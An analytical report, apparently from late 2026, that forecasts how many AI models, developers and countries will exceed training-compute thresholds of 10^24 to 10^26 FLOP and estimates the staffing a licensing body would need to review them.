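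Parekh also says that GPT-6 Astra took 50 million times as much computation as GPT-1, which needed 18 quintillion operations. That works out at 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

Even a large error in the estimate would probably leave GPT-6 Astra above 10^26 FLOP. The chance that it exceeded 10^26 is about 99% if the estimate is as accurate as Epoch AI's benchmark method, and about 86% if it is only as accurate as the "Speculative" label implies. The estimate and the disclosure are compatible because they concern different developers. One leading developer probably used around 9 × 10^26 FLOP for its largest model, while another released frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

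### Growth of the largest run

Epoch AI projected that the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would have risen from Grok-3's level in February 2025 to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra already led Epoch AI's capability rankings. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is less than a fifth of that and only twice Grok-3's, so the largest run grew about 1.5-fold a year between the two models.

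This comparison may understate growth, because Grok-3 was unusually large for its time. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra, growth was about 2.9-fold a year. GPT-6 Astra may also not be the largest run of 2026, since the Times compared only OpenAI's GPT models. But a run on Epoch AI's trend would be more than five times larger than GPT-6 Astra, and there is no public sign of one.

Developers did have the hardware for it. In June 2025 the largest data center on Epoch AI's list, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had computing power equivalent to 300,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, it could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 100 days. If the computing power of the largest data center kept doubling every seven months, a single site could perform almost 6 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time by December 2026. This is close to the trend in Epoch AI's projection, which seems to have been right about the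 hardware but too high on the share of computing time developers would give to one model.

Some of the delay is also deliberate. 机器之心 reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Nesov expects that run to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is less than the 6 × 10^27 he had predicted for a frontier model of 2027 but still five times his figure for Fable. Anthropic doesn't appear to be planning to stay below 10^26 FLOP, though it may be able to do so and remain at the frontier.

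### Total compute and the share that goes to training

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that installed AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a recent year, whereas Kumar and Manning forecast growth of 4.1-fold a year. After two years at the lower rate, total capacity would be 2.5 times smaller than they assumed. That would reduce the yearly count of models over the threshold by about six, for any threshold smaller than the largest training run.

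New chips could narrow the gap. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in chip sales has continued to slow since 2024, though the evidence isn't statistically significant. The slowdown may just be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. By contrast, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

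Frontier developers' compute has also been growing faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute rose during 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers, including OpenAI, together probably still had less than half, which leaves them room to expand. If a leading company's share grows 1.5-fold a year, as Dean assumed, and the world's capacity grows 2.6-fold, that company's compute grows 3.9-fold. So 4.1-fold growth is too high for the whole world but about right for the companies most likely to train above 10^26.

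No public data show what share of this compute goes to training released models, but indirect evidence suggests that it is well below the 40% that Kumar and Manning assumed. Anthropic's disclosure is the clearest example. The data center that Amazon built for the company, using hardware from mid-2025, could perform 10^26 FLOP in under ten days, so training ten models of that size would take about three months at this one site. Anthropic must use the rest of its compute for other purposes.

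OpenAI seems to be spending more of its research budget on running models. Its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026. The share left for final training runs is therefore probably falling, although this use started from a low base and can't keep doubling monthly for long.

Only a change in the training share would affect Kumar and Manning's forecast. If the share halved between 2024 and 2026, developers would have trained about four fewer models above each threshold in 2026.

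### Algorithmic progress

Neither projection includes algorithmic progress. Published estimates of its rate ranged from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year in May 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the rate greatly affects which models a fixed threshold covers. To match Grok-3 two years after its release, a developer would need 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the slowest rate, which is still above 10^26, but only 1.6 × 10^25 at the fastest, which is just above the EU's threshold. If the true rate is near the top of the range, frontier models below 10^26 FLOP are unsurprising.

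In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pre-training loss of the company's base models back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures for the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. METR's range for the speed-up is four to ten times, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

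These data don't support a sevenfold acceleration in algorithmic progress. Bigger runs also reduce loss, and GPT-6 Astra probably took four or five times as much compute as GPT-4.5. The test sample is all code, so a change in the training data could improve the score without making the model better at everything else. Capability scores did not speed up by a similar amount. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks that efficiency gains are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research, which is a plausible judgement rather than a measurement.

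Anthropic's loss data look much less dramatic. 机器之心 describes the company's curve as turning sharply downward in 2026, but the values it prints show only a modest speed-up among released models:

| Period | Models | Fall in loss | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2025 | Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.313 to 0.279 | 0.018 |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview | 0.279 to 0.250 | 0.025 |
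| April to September 2026 | Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 | 0.250 to 0.237 | 0.031 |

The last rate uses 机器之心's September date for Fable 5.2, and a later date would lower it. Anthropic's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.225, and the rate from Mythos Preview to that model is 0.043, about 2.4 times the rate in the first period. But METR's fit leaves out OpenAI's unreleased model, so the fair comparison is with Anthropic's released models, whose loss fell less than twice as fast after April 2026 as in the first period. The two companies measured loss on different text, so only the changes in pace are comparable. One company's sevenfold jump is not good evidence of what happened across the industry.

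Loss also does not reflect improvements from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same pre-training loss, but on Anthropic's internal capability index they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores only 137. A forecaster who inferred compute from capabilities would therefore rank GPT-4.5 and o3 in the wrong order.

Nesov estimates that the new methods of 2026 made pre-training about three times as efficient. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer using those methods would need about 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. By that estimate, a model as good as Anthropic's best would still have been close to the 10^26 line in December 2026, but further gains of the same size would put it well below.

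How this affects the number of models above 10^26 depends on what developers do with the savings. They could train equally good models with smaller runs, which lowers the count, or keep the runs large and get better models. In 2026 they seem to have done both. OpenAI's largest training runs kept growing, while most of Anthropic's models stayed below 10^26.

### A revised estimate for 10^26

The three cases below apply the new evidence to the formula: new models a year = (total training compute ÷ largest run) × ln(largest run ÷ threshold). All three take the largest run as 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, for Grok 4, and 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026, for GPT-6 Astra. They differ in how the largest run changes after 2026 and in the largest model share.

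The first case keeps Kumar and Manning's 4.1-fold growth and their central share of 0.158. In the second, the largest run grows 2.6-fold a year, in line with installed chips. In the third, it grows only 1.7-fold a year, reaching Nesov's 1.5 × 10^27 in 2027, and the largest model share is 0.3.

The higher share, 0.3, is included because a share of 0.158 implies 14 new models above 10^26 in 2026, or nearly three from each of the five best-resourced developers, and Anthropic probably had about two. A share of 0.3 implies seven. Epoch AI's inputs also give about seven. With the largest run at 9 × 10^26, the 10^26 threshold is about a tenth of the largest run, and the median scenario has about seven models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run.

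| Stock above 10^26 FLOP | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold growth, share 0.158 | 24 | 47 | 79 |
| 2.6-fold growth, share 0.158 | 24 | 44 | 70 |
| 1.7-fold growth, share 0.3 | 13 | 22 | 33 |
| *Kumar and Manning, published* | *24 [12–38]* | *47 [27–81]* | *81 [45–148]* |
| *Epoch AI, median scenario* | *30* | *80* | *about 140 to 160* |

The first case almost reproduces the published medians, so a largest 2026 run 40% smaller than Kumar and Manning expected barely changes their forecast. Slower growth lowers the count at the end of 2028 by another nine models. The largest model share has a much bigger effect. With a share of 0.3 and 2.6-fold growth, the stock in 2028 would be 37 models, only slightly more than in the third case.

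A sensible planning range, based on judgement rather than a confidence interval, is therefore about 20 to 45 models at the end of 2027 and 30 to 70 at the end of 2028. What Anthropic disclosed makes the lower half of each range somewhat more likely. An unknown run three times the size of GPT-6 Astra would add about seven models a year to the second case, bringing its total to 91 by the end of 2028. If every developer instead followed the path Kaplan describes and kept its runs below 10^26, the stock would stop growing.

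Kumar and Manning's figures for 10^26 are still usable, but their medians now look like the upper end of what to expect, and the third case falls below their 90% interval in both 2027 and 2028. Epoch AI's median scenario is no longer a good guide beyond the start of 2027, because it relies on a largest training run several times bigger than any known one. Its conservative scenario, with 10 models at the start of 2027 and 61 by 2030, has held up better, although Epoch AI based that scenario on disappointing AI progress and progress has been strong.

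The figures for lower thresholds need much less revision. At 10^25 FLOP, the formula with a largest run of 9 × 10^26 and the original largest model share gives 28 new models in 2026, against the published 32. Kumar and Manning's estimate of 77 [51–119] models in total by the end of the year remains reasonable, particularly since McCandlish expects a 10^25 threshold to cover more Claude models than a 10^26 threshold. At 10^24, the same calculation gives 43 new models instead of 46. A higher largest model share would lower both counts of new models, but including the models missing from Epoch AI's database would raise them, and at 10^24 the increase could easily exceed the reduction.

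## From models to developers and countries

Neither projection forecasts how many developers or countries will cross a threshold. Epoch AI leaves the number of developers to future work, and Kumar and Manning simulate models without assigning them to anyone. A rough estimate could come from either counting the developers behind existing models and extending the trend, or working out how many organisations could get the hardware.

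### Who made the 33 models

Twelve companies made the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP. The list does not include countries, so this table uses each parent company's home country.

| Country | Developers (models above 10^25) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (8), Google (6), Anthropic (5), Meta (2), xAI (2), Inflection (2), Nvidia (1) | 26 |
| China | Zhipu (2), ByteDance (1), Huawei (1) | 4 |
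| France | Mistral (2) | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco (1) | 1 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33.

Saudi Arabia's place in the table is uncertain because it depends on one model, Aramco Metabrain AI, for which Epoch AI has a low-precision estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If that estimate is about as accurate as the benchmark method, there is a 54% chance that the model's actual training compute was above the threshold.

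The list could also be missing developers, especially small or unfamiliar ones, which Epoch AI reviewed only briefly. One of the 22 models it could not rule out is Kling, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Kuaishou would be a thirteenth developer. Epoch AI reviewed Microsoft's releases closely and found no model above the threshold, although the company has enough chips to train one.

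Two developers on the list are above 10^26 FLOP, xAI (with Grok-3) and Anthropic (with Claude Opus 4), and both are American. Later evidence still points to two developers, but with OpenAI in place of Anthropic. Anthropic's disclosure makes it less likely that Claude Opus 4 was above the threshold, while the chips and training time used for GPT-4.5 suggest that OpenAI had crossed it.

### Newcomers became rarer

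Sorting the same 33 models by date shows when each developer first appeared:

| Period | Models above 10^25 | Developers appearing for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 3 |
| 2024 | 17 | 8 |
| First half of 2025 | 12 | 1 (Huawei) |

Nearly half of the models released in 2024 came from developers new to the list. In the first half of 2025 the share fell to one in twelve, while companies already on the list released models faster than before. Some of the drop may be due to delays in finding models, since a large model from an obscure developer takes longer to find than one from Google. But one would also expect a drop once all the companies with the money and chips to cross the threshold have done so.

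A count of every company that has trained a model above 10^25 includes Inflection, which stopped competing in 2024 when Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. That count was 12 in mid-2025, but a body that supervises only active developers would have had 11 to deal with.

### The tally in December 2026

There is at least some public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Google and Meta probably have too. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) names both among the five developers with the most computing capacity in 2025 and 2026, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. Training a model of that size would take only a small part of their capacity, so it would be odd if either had never done it, though Anthropic did stay below 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 models. The best guess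 is therefore five developers, all American.

Epoch AI says its five developers are all US-based partly because its researchers know the American industry better. It has not yet published comparable estimates for the leading Chinese labs. A Chinese developer may be above 10^26 FLOP, but no public estimate puts one there.

The counts at 10^25 are less certain. *Models Table*, a running list of more than 700 language models, includes early 2026 releases from several companies outside the twelve, including Alibaba, MiniMax, Xiaomi and YuanLabAI in China and Sarvam in India. It gives parameter counts but not training compute, and its figures for closed models look like outside guesses.

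Parameter counts do allow a rough check. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has about a trillion parameters. If it used 5% of them on each token, which is a guess, it would need

10^25 ÷ (6 × 5 × 10^10) = 3.3 × 10^13

or 33 trillion training tokens to reach the line. That is a lot, but one of the European Commission's examples used 36 trillion. YuanLabAI's Yuan3.0-Ultra, with 1.5 trillion parameters, would need 22 trillion tokens on the same assumption. Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model would need 16 trillion even if it used every parameter on every token, so it is a much weaker candidate. Models with a trillion parameters are now common enough that several new developers could be just above the EU's line or just below it, and nobody outside the companies can tell which.

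Kumar and Manning's median estimate is 77 models above 10^25 at the end of 2026. At the mid-2025 ratio of 2.75 models per developer, that would mean 28 developers. If only one in twelve new models came from a new developer, it would mean 16.

### Bracketing 2028

The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP. If the ratio of models to developers stays at 2.75, those models will come from 60 developers. If no new developer trains a model above the threshold, the dozen that already have will average about 14 each.

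Neither extreme is likely. A constant ratio of models to developers is unrealistic because the same companies release new models year after year, which tends to raise the ratio. It was 1.3 at the end of 2023 and 1.9 a year later. The estimate of a dozen developers assumes no newcomers, but the early 2026 releases suggest that there are some. Applying the newcomer rate from the first half of 2025 to the remaining 132 models adds 11 developers, for a total of 23. This estimate is rough because the rate is based on a single company, Huawei. With two newcomers in that half-year instead of one, the total would have been 35.

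Another approach is to assume that the number of developers within a given factor of the largest training run stays the same. In mid-2025, the largest run used 46 times 10^25 FLOP, and 12 developers were above 10^25. If the largest run grows 2.6-fold a year from the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, it will reach about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 2028, which is 61 times 10^26. About a dozen developers should then be above 10^26.

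The same reasoning gives an estimate for the 10^25 threshold in 2028. Scher and colleagues put 50 to 100 models above 10^24 in mid-2025, which means 18 to 36 developers at 2.75 models per developer. The largest run was then 460 times the 10^24 threshold. In 2028 the largest run would be about 600 times the 10^25 threshold, so a similar number of developers should be above it. This agrees well with the 23 to 35 developers estimated by counting newcomers, although both calculations use the same list of 33 models.

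### What it takes to reach each line

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed for 100 days performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Dividing each threshold by that number gives the number of H100s needed to reach it in 100 days. The purchase costs below use Epoch AI's range of $24,000 to $48,000 per chip, and the rental costs use $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

| Line (FLOP) | H100s for a 100-day run | Cost to buy | Cost to rent for the run |
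|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | $7–14 million | $1–2 million |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | $70–140 million | $10–21 million |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | $0.7–1.4 billion | $100–210 million |

Renting costs about a seventh as much as buying, which greatly increases the number of possible entrants. A mid-sized company or a government ministry could find $15 million for a national language model, but far fewer could find a billion dollars for a cluster.

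A developer could also reach 10^26 with only about 11,000 H100s by training for nine months. Switching to an 8-bit number format could halve that number again if utilisation did not fall.

The final run is only part of the cost, though. If a developer spent about 10% of its research compute budget on final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, it would spend one or two billion dollars on rented compute for each model at 10^26 FLOP, before paying any researchers. A developer following the frontier can spend much less, because others have already published many of the methods and found out what doesn't work. The table is therefore a fair guide to what a follower pays, but it understates the cost of competing at the frontier.

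The hardware needed to reach a fixed threshold will keep getting cheaper, halving in price roughly every 2.6 years at Epoch AI's rate of 1.3-fold yearly improvement in price-performance. A cluster that cost a billion dollars in early 2025 would cost about $350 million at the end of 2028. If rental prices fell at the same rate, a 10^26 run would then cost $36 million to $73 million. It wouldn't fall to the 2025 price of a 10^25 run until about 2034.

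So falling hardware prices alone would let more developers reach a fixed threshold only slowly. In the formula based on Kumar and Manning's assumptions, the number of models above a threshold grows mainly because developers spend more, which they can do only if investors or governments supply the money. This is a reason to doubt the constant ratio and the estimate of 60 developers based on it.

### Who has the chips

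At the end of 2025, the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The world total was then equivalent to about 20 million H100s. That would leave the equivalent of at least 10 million for everyone else, enough for roughly 350 clusters that could each reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

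Far fewer than 350 other developers will appear, because those chips are scattered over many sites and their owners use most of them to run models, recommend videos or serve paying customers. But even if only 2% of the chips were free for large training runs, they would be enough for 25 runs a year at 10^26, or 250 at 10^25. The formula with updated inputs gives 28 new models above 10^25 from all developers in 2026. The world's stock of chips therefore does not limit the number of developers at either threshold.

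The supply of compute for other developers may tighten if Anthropic and OpenAI keep expanding their compute faster than the world total grows, as Epoch AI expects. Their income helps fund this expansion. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Large Chinese technology groups can pay for training with income from their other businesses, but smaller labs such as MiniMax have less money from other sources.

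This gap in income is strong evidence that few companies will be at the frontier, where costs keep rising, but weaker evidence that few will cross a fixed threshold. A company with a tenth of OpenAI's revenue may be unable to match OpenAI's largest training run, but that run used about 90 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the company could still cross the threshold comfortably. By 2028, there could easily be five companies at the frontier and 30 above 10^25 FLOP.

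A count of how many companies control clusters of 290, 2,900 and 29,000 chips would be better than these guesses, but public estimates don't cover holdings nearly that small. Epoch AI's figures on who uses AI chips cover only the five giants, each of which could cross all three thresholds many times over.

### Official estimates

The US government has published the only numerical estimate of covered companies. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and computing clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second (Federal Register, 2024). The department estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded these thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms.

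That range is wide, given that the department had sent a mandatory survey to likely developers eight months earlier. The lower bound of zero makes sense for models, since the department also thought that the threshold was above all or virtually all models in use. The estimate is hard to compare with a count of developers because it includes any company that merely owns a big enough cluster and leaves out foreign companies. The department expected the number to rise as the technology spread, unless it raised the thresholds.

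Three to five American developers above 10^26 in December 2026 fits within the range, but so would almost any plausible number.

Providers must notify the European Commission if they have models above 10^25, so it ought to know how many such providers there are, but it has not published a figure. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) refers only to a "small number of providers" with duties for systemic risk. In August 2026 the Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act. Zhang Ying's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, says more than 30 companies received one, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) says dozens did. The Commission has not released the full list of recipients.

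The requests went to providers of general-purpose models, for which the Commission's rough test is 10^23 FLOP, so we can't conclude that 30 developers are above 10^25. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, but it doesn't give the number of these providers.

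The signatories of the European Commission's voluntary code of practice still give a rough upper limit on the number of developers. The Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models have signed the code. The published list has 28 full signatories, many of them small firms that are very unlikely to have trained a model above 10^25. It includes four of the twelve developers on Epoch AI's list (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral), and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Amazon and Microsoft also signed and could have passed the threshold by now. If these seven are a majority of the relevant providers, there can be at most 13 in total.

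The limit rises by two for each additional signatory found to have such a model. Cohere and IBM are the most likely to have one. The limit also covers only models on the EU market. Meta and all three Chinese developers on the mid-2025 list are not signatories, and some of the Chinese developers may not offer their large models in Europe. Even so, the count of about a dozen providers in the EU suggests that the worldwide total is in the lower half of the range of 16 to 28.

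Companies that modify other people's models don't yet add to the number of developers. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in 2025 that, on the Commission's assumptions, no existing modification was large enough to make a company responsible for a systemic-risk model. That could change, because a large enough modification doesn't require much money. When a modifier can't find out the original model's compute, the cutoff is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which about 960 rented H100s could perform in 100 days for $3.5 million to $7 million.

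### Planning figures

These ranges are judgements based on the combined evidence. The row for 10^24 has the weakest support because nobody has published a list of developers at that level.

| Line (FLOP) | Developers, December 2026 | Developers, end of 2028 | Countries, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 3 to 6 | 8 to 20 | 2 to 4 |
| 10^25 | 15 to 25 | 20 to 35 | 5 to 10 |
| 10^24 | 30 to 60 | 60 to 120 | 10 to 25 |

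The figures for 10^24 come mostly from dividing the estimated number of models (155 at the end of 2026 and 275 at the end of 2028) by 2.75. Only some of the models missing from Epoch AI's database would raise these figures, because others come from developers already above the threshold, such as Google and Alibaba.

Countries are harder to forecast than companies because a single government project can add a country to the count. By 2028, the United States is certain to have a model above 10^26 FLOP, and China is very likely to have one. France or a Gulf state is the most plausible addition. At 10^24 FLOP, a training run costs so little that the number of countries depends mainly on how many want their own model.

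### Which country a training run belongs to

These country figures assign each model by the headquarters of its developer's parent company, but other methods are possible. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini and Veo, has its head office in London. If its six models on the mid-2025 list counted as British, the United States would have 20 models instead of 26, and the list would cover five countries.

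Rented hardware creates a bigger problem. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* discusses whether compute that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models should count as OpenAI's, a choice that could change the estimates by around 10% to 25%. Assigning compute to the developer or to the cloud company makes no difference to the country count when both are American, but it does when they are from different countries.

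Take a French company that rents 29,000 H100s in Norway from an American cloud provider, trains a model just above 10^26 FLOP and sells it across the EU. Four countries or blocs have some claim to regulate it:

| Basis for attribution | Responsible party | Where the run counts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's nationality | The French company | France |
| Ownership of the chips | The cloud provider | United States |
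| Location of the chips | The data center's operator | Norway |
| Market for the model | The French company | European Union |

Existing and proposed rules link models to countries in different ways. The European Commission applies the EU's rules to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The proposed American rule went mainly by nationality. It covered companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches, as well as American citizens, permanent residents and anyone located in the United States. MIRI's draft treaty would send inspectors to the training site, so for a model trained in Norway they would need access to Norway, whatever the developer's nationality.

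The American rule would not have required anyone to report this run. The French company is not a "covered U.S. person". The cloud provider is one, but 29,000 H100s have a combined peak speed of at most 5.7 × 10^19 operations per second, little more than half the threshold for clusters. A separate foreign subsidiary might also have fallen outside the rule, since the definition mentions foreign branches but not foreign subsidiaries.

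An international body could close that gap by requiring both the developer and the hardware's owner to report every run, and checking the two reports against each other. It would then need to assign each run to one country so that its totals don't count the run twice. The developer's home country is the natural choice for licensing, because the developer decides what to train and holds the information that reviewers need. For inspections, the location of the chips matters more. Norway could have no developers above 10^26 and still host several of the sites that inspectors must visit.

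Joint training raises a similar question. Suppose companies in three countries each supply 4 × 10^25 FLOP towards one model. The total, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, is above a threshold of 10^26, but each company's share is below it. A threshold that applied to each share separately would be trivial to evade, so the whole run has to count. The result is one model, three developers and up to three countries. The body would have to name a lead developer or accept that its country figures add up to more than the number of models.

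## Turning the counts into a review workload

To plan its staffing, a licensing body has to estimate how many reviews it will do each year and how many hours each will take. The forecasts give a usable range for the number of reviews. The hours per review are much harder to estimate, and they affect the total workload far more.

### From new models to reviews

The calculation starts with the number of new models each year, approximated by the difference between Kumar and Manning's year-end medians. This difference isn't exactly the median number of new models, but the other errors here are bigger. The row for 10^24 FLOP uses the lower-bound estimate derived from Kumar and Manning's assumptions, and the revised row for 10^26 uses the two cases with slower growth.

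| New models above | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (derived) | 47 | 55 | 63 |
| 10^25 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| 10^26 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| 10^26 (revised) | 7–14 | 9–20 | 11–26 |
| 10^27 | 2 | 8 | 17 |

These counts cover released models. A licensing body would also receive applications for runs that developers later cancel and for runs whose models they keep for internal use. The rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have required quarterly reports on plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. A single planned run could therefore have appeared in two reports before it started. Nobody has counted the runs that never lead to a release, so the calculation below assumes one for every four released models.

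A scheme that controls release as well as training also needs a second review before deployment, once there is a finished model to test.

Then there are derivative models. The EU's one-third test would catch almost none of them at present, but a body that cares about capabilities would want to look again when a developer adds a lot of reinforcement learning to an existing model. Suppose that one released model in four gets an update that large. Then

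reviews per released model = 1.25 before training + 1 before release + 0.25 for updates = 2.5

After three adjustments, the 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 would lead to 120 reviews. All three adjustments are guesses, and a treaty body could replace them with real figures after a year of applications.

The body would also monitor models already in use. If each model stays in use for two years, the body would have 88 models above 10^25 to monitor at the end of 2028, all added in 2027 and 2028, out of a full stock of 165. Two years is probably too short for open models, since nobody can recall their weights.

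### How long a review takes

Existing testing bodies don't appear to publish the hours they spend on each model. Their budgets, staff and output still set rough limits.

The best figures are for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for national security risks. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts CAISI's funding at $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024 to 2026, and the US think tank IFP adds a $10 million loan spread over the last two of those years. That makes about $34 million by the date of the announcement, or $850,000 per evaluation. IFP puts the full cost of a technical post at about $350,000 a year. If a reviewer works 1,600 hours a year after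 leave and training, $850,000 pays for about 3,900 hours of a reviewer's time.

This is an upper bound, because CAISI also develops standards and advises other agencies. In IFP's plan for a fully funded CAISI, monitoring AI and running evaluations take 26% of the spending on the center's four main tasks. If past spending was split the same way, each evaluation took about 1,000 hours.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It has been evaluating frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and had tested more than 30 by early 2026, according to a summary of its work on the third-party site Longterm Wiki. If it had 100 technical staff throughout, that would be nearly eight staff-years per model, or about 12,000 hours. The true figure must be much lower, since many staff do research rather than testing,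 but this estimate suggests that 4,000 hours for a thorough review isn't absurd.

Narrow tests can be quick. AISI's testers got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the announcement, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But a licensing body would have to examine how developers train their leading models, and AISI doesn't receive that information.

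Reviewing a developer's written safety case can take one to three months. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March, 29 days after the date of the report, and also had to assess a revised version from 3 March. Its review of a single section of Anthropic's February risk report, which it also had to do twice, came out on 8 May, about three months after the report. These are elapsed times, and the hours of work could be much lower.

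The proposed US reporting rule gives a rough guide to the workload of a pure paperwork check. The Commerce Department estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. SIIA (2024), a trade association, divides this among the 15 companies that might be covered and gets about 333 hours each, or 83 hours per quarterly report. These hours cover writing the reports, not reviewing them. CCIA (2024), another trade association, warned that quarterly reports would also burden the department, which would have to review large amounts of information quickly.

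These figures suggest three levels of review:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work involved | Read the developer's reports and ask questions | Run existing tests and check the safety case | Design new tests, inspect code and data, visit the site |
| Hours per review | 100 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Hours per year to monitor one model | 40 | 200 | 1,000 |

The monitoring hours are guesses. MIRI's draft treaty, with its joint American and Chinese inspections, would be at the high level or beyond it.

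### How many reviewers

The number of reviewers is

staff = (new reviews × hours each + models monitored × hours each) ÷ working hours per reviewer

For the 10^25 threshold in 2028, with middle hours, this gives

(120 × 1,000 + 88 × 200) ÷ 1,600 = 86 reviewers

The same calculation for every threshold in 2028, using unrounded numbers of reviews:

| Line (FLOP) | Reviews | Models monitored | Staff, low hours | Staff, middle hours | Staff, high hours |
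|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 158 | 118 | 13 | 113 | 468 |
| 10^25 | 120 | 88 | 10 | 86 | 355 |
| 10^26 | 85 | 57 | 7 | 60 | 248 |
| 10^26 (revised) | 28–65 | 20–46 | 2–5 | 20–46 | 81–191 |
| 10^27 | 43 | 25 | 3 | 30 | 122 |

The number of staff needed depends much more on the depth of review than on the forecast. At 10^25, it is 36 times larger at high hours than at low hours. Replacing the median flow with the yearly increases at the top of Kumar and Manning's interval (82 new models in 2027 and 105 in 2028) only about doubles the staff, from 86 to 187 at middle hours. The choice of threshold also matters less than one would guess from the debate about it. Moving from 10^25 to 10^26 reduces the number of reviewers by 30% on the published forecast, but by 46% to 77% on the revised one.

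The table leaves out the people who build the tests. IFP would spend $24.6 million a year on developing evaluations and standards, nearly twice what it would spend on monitoring and running evaluations. That would fund about 70 more technical posts at $350,000 each, and the number hardly depends on how many models cross the threshold. IFP points out that most tests can run for years once built, so this team could shrink later. IFP's plan and existing bodies also need about one support worker for every six to ten technical staff.

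The International Atomic Energy Agency makes roughly 3,000 inspections and other field checks of nuclear sites a year, which take about 14,000 days in total, or under five days each. The 120 reviews above 10^25 FLOP would take about 15,000 working days at the middle estimate of hours per review, or 125 days each. The total effort is similar, but nuclear inspectors repeat short, standard procedures at known sites, while AI reviewers have few standard procedures.

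### What existing bodies could handle

Before enforcement began in August 2026, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The EU doesn't approve training runs in advance. If each released model is reviewed once, and unreleased runs and updates aren't reviewed, the 2028 workload at 10^25 falls from 86 reviewers to 41. The current safety unit could just about manage middle-level reviews of every model in the world above the EU's threshold, if its staff did nothing else. It would have fewer to review because some of those models won't be on the EU market.

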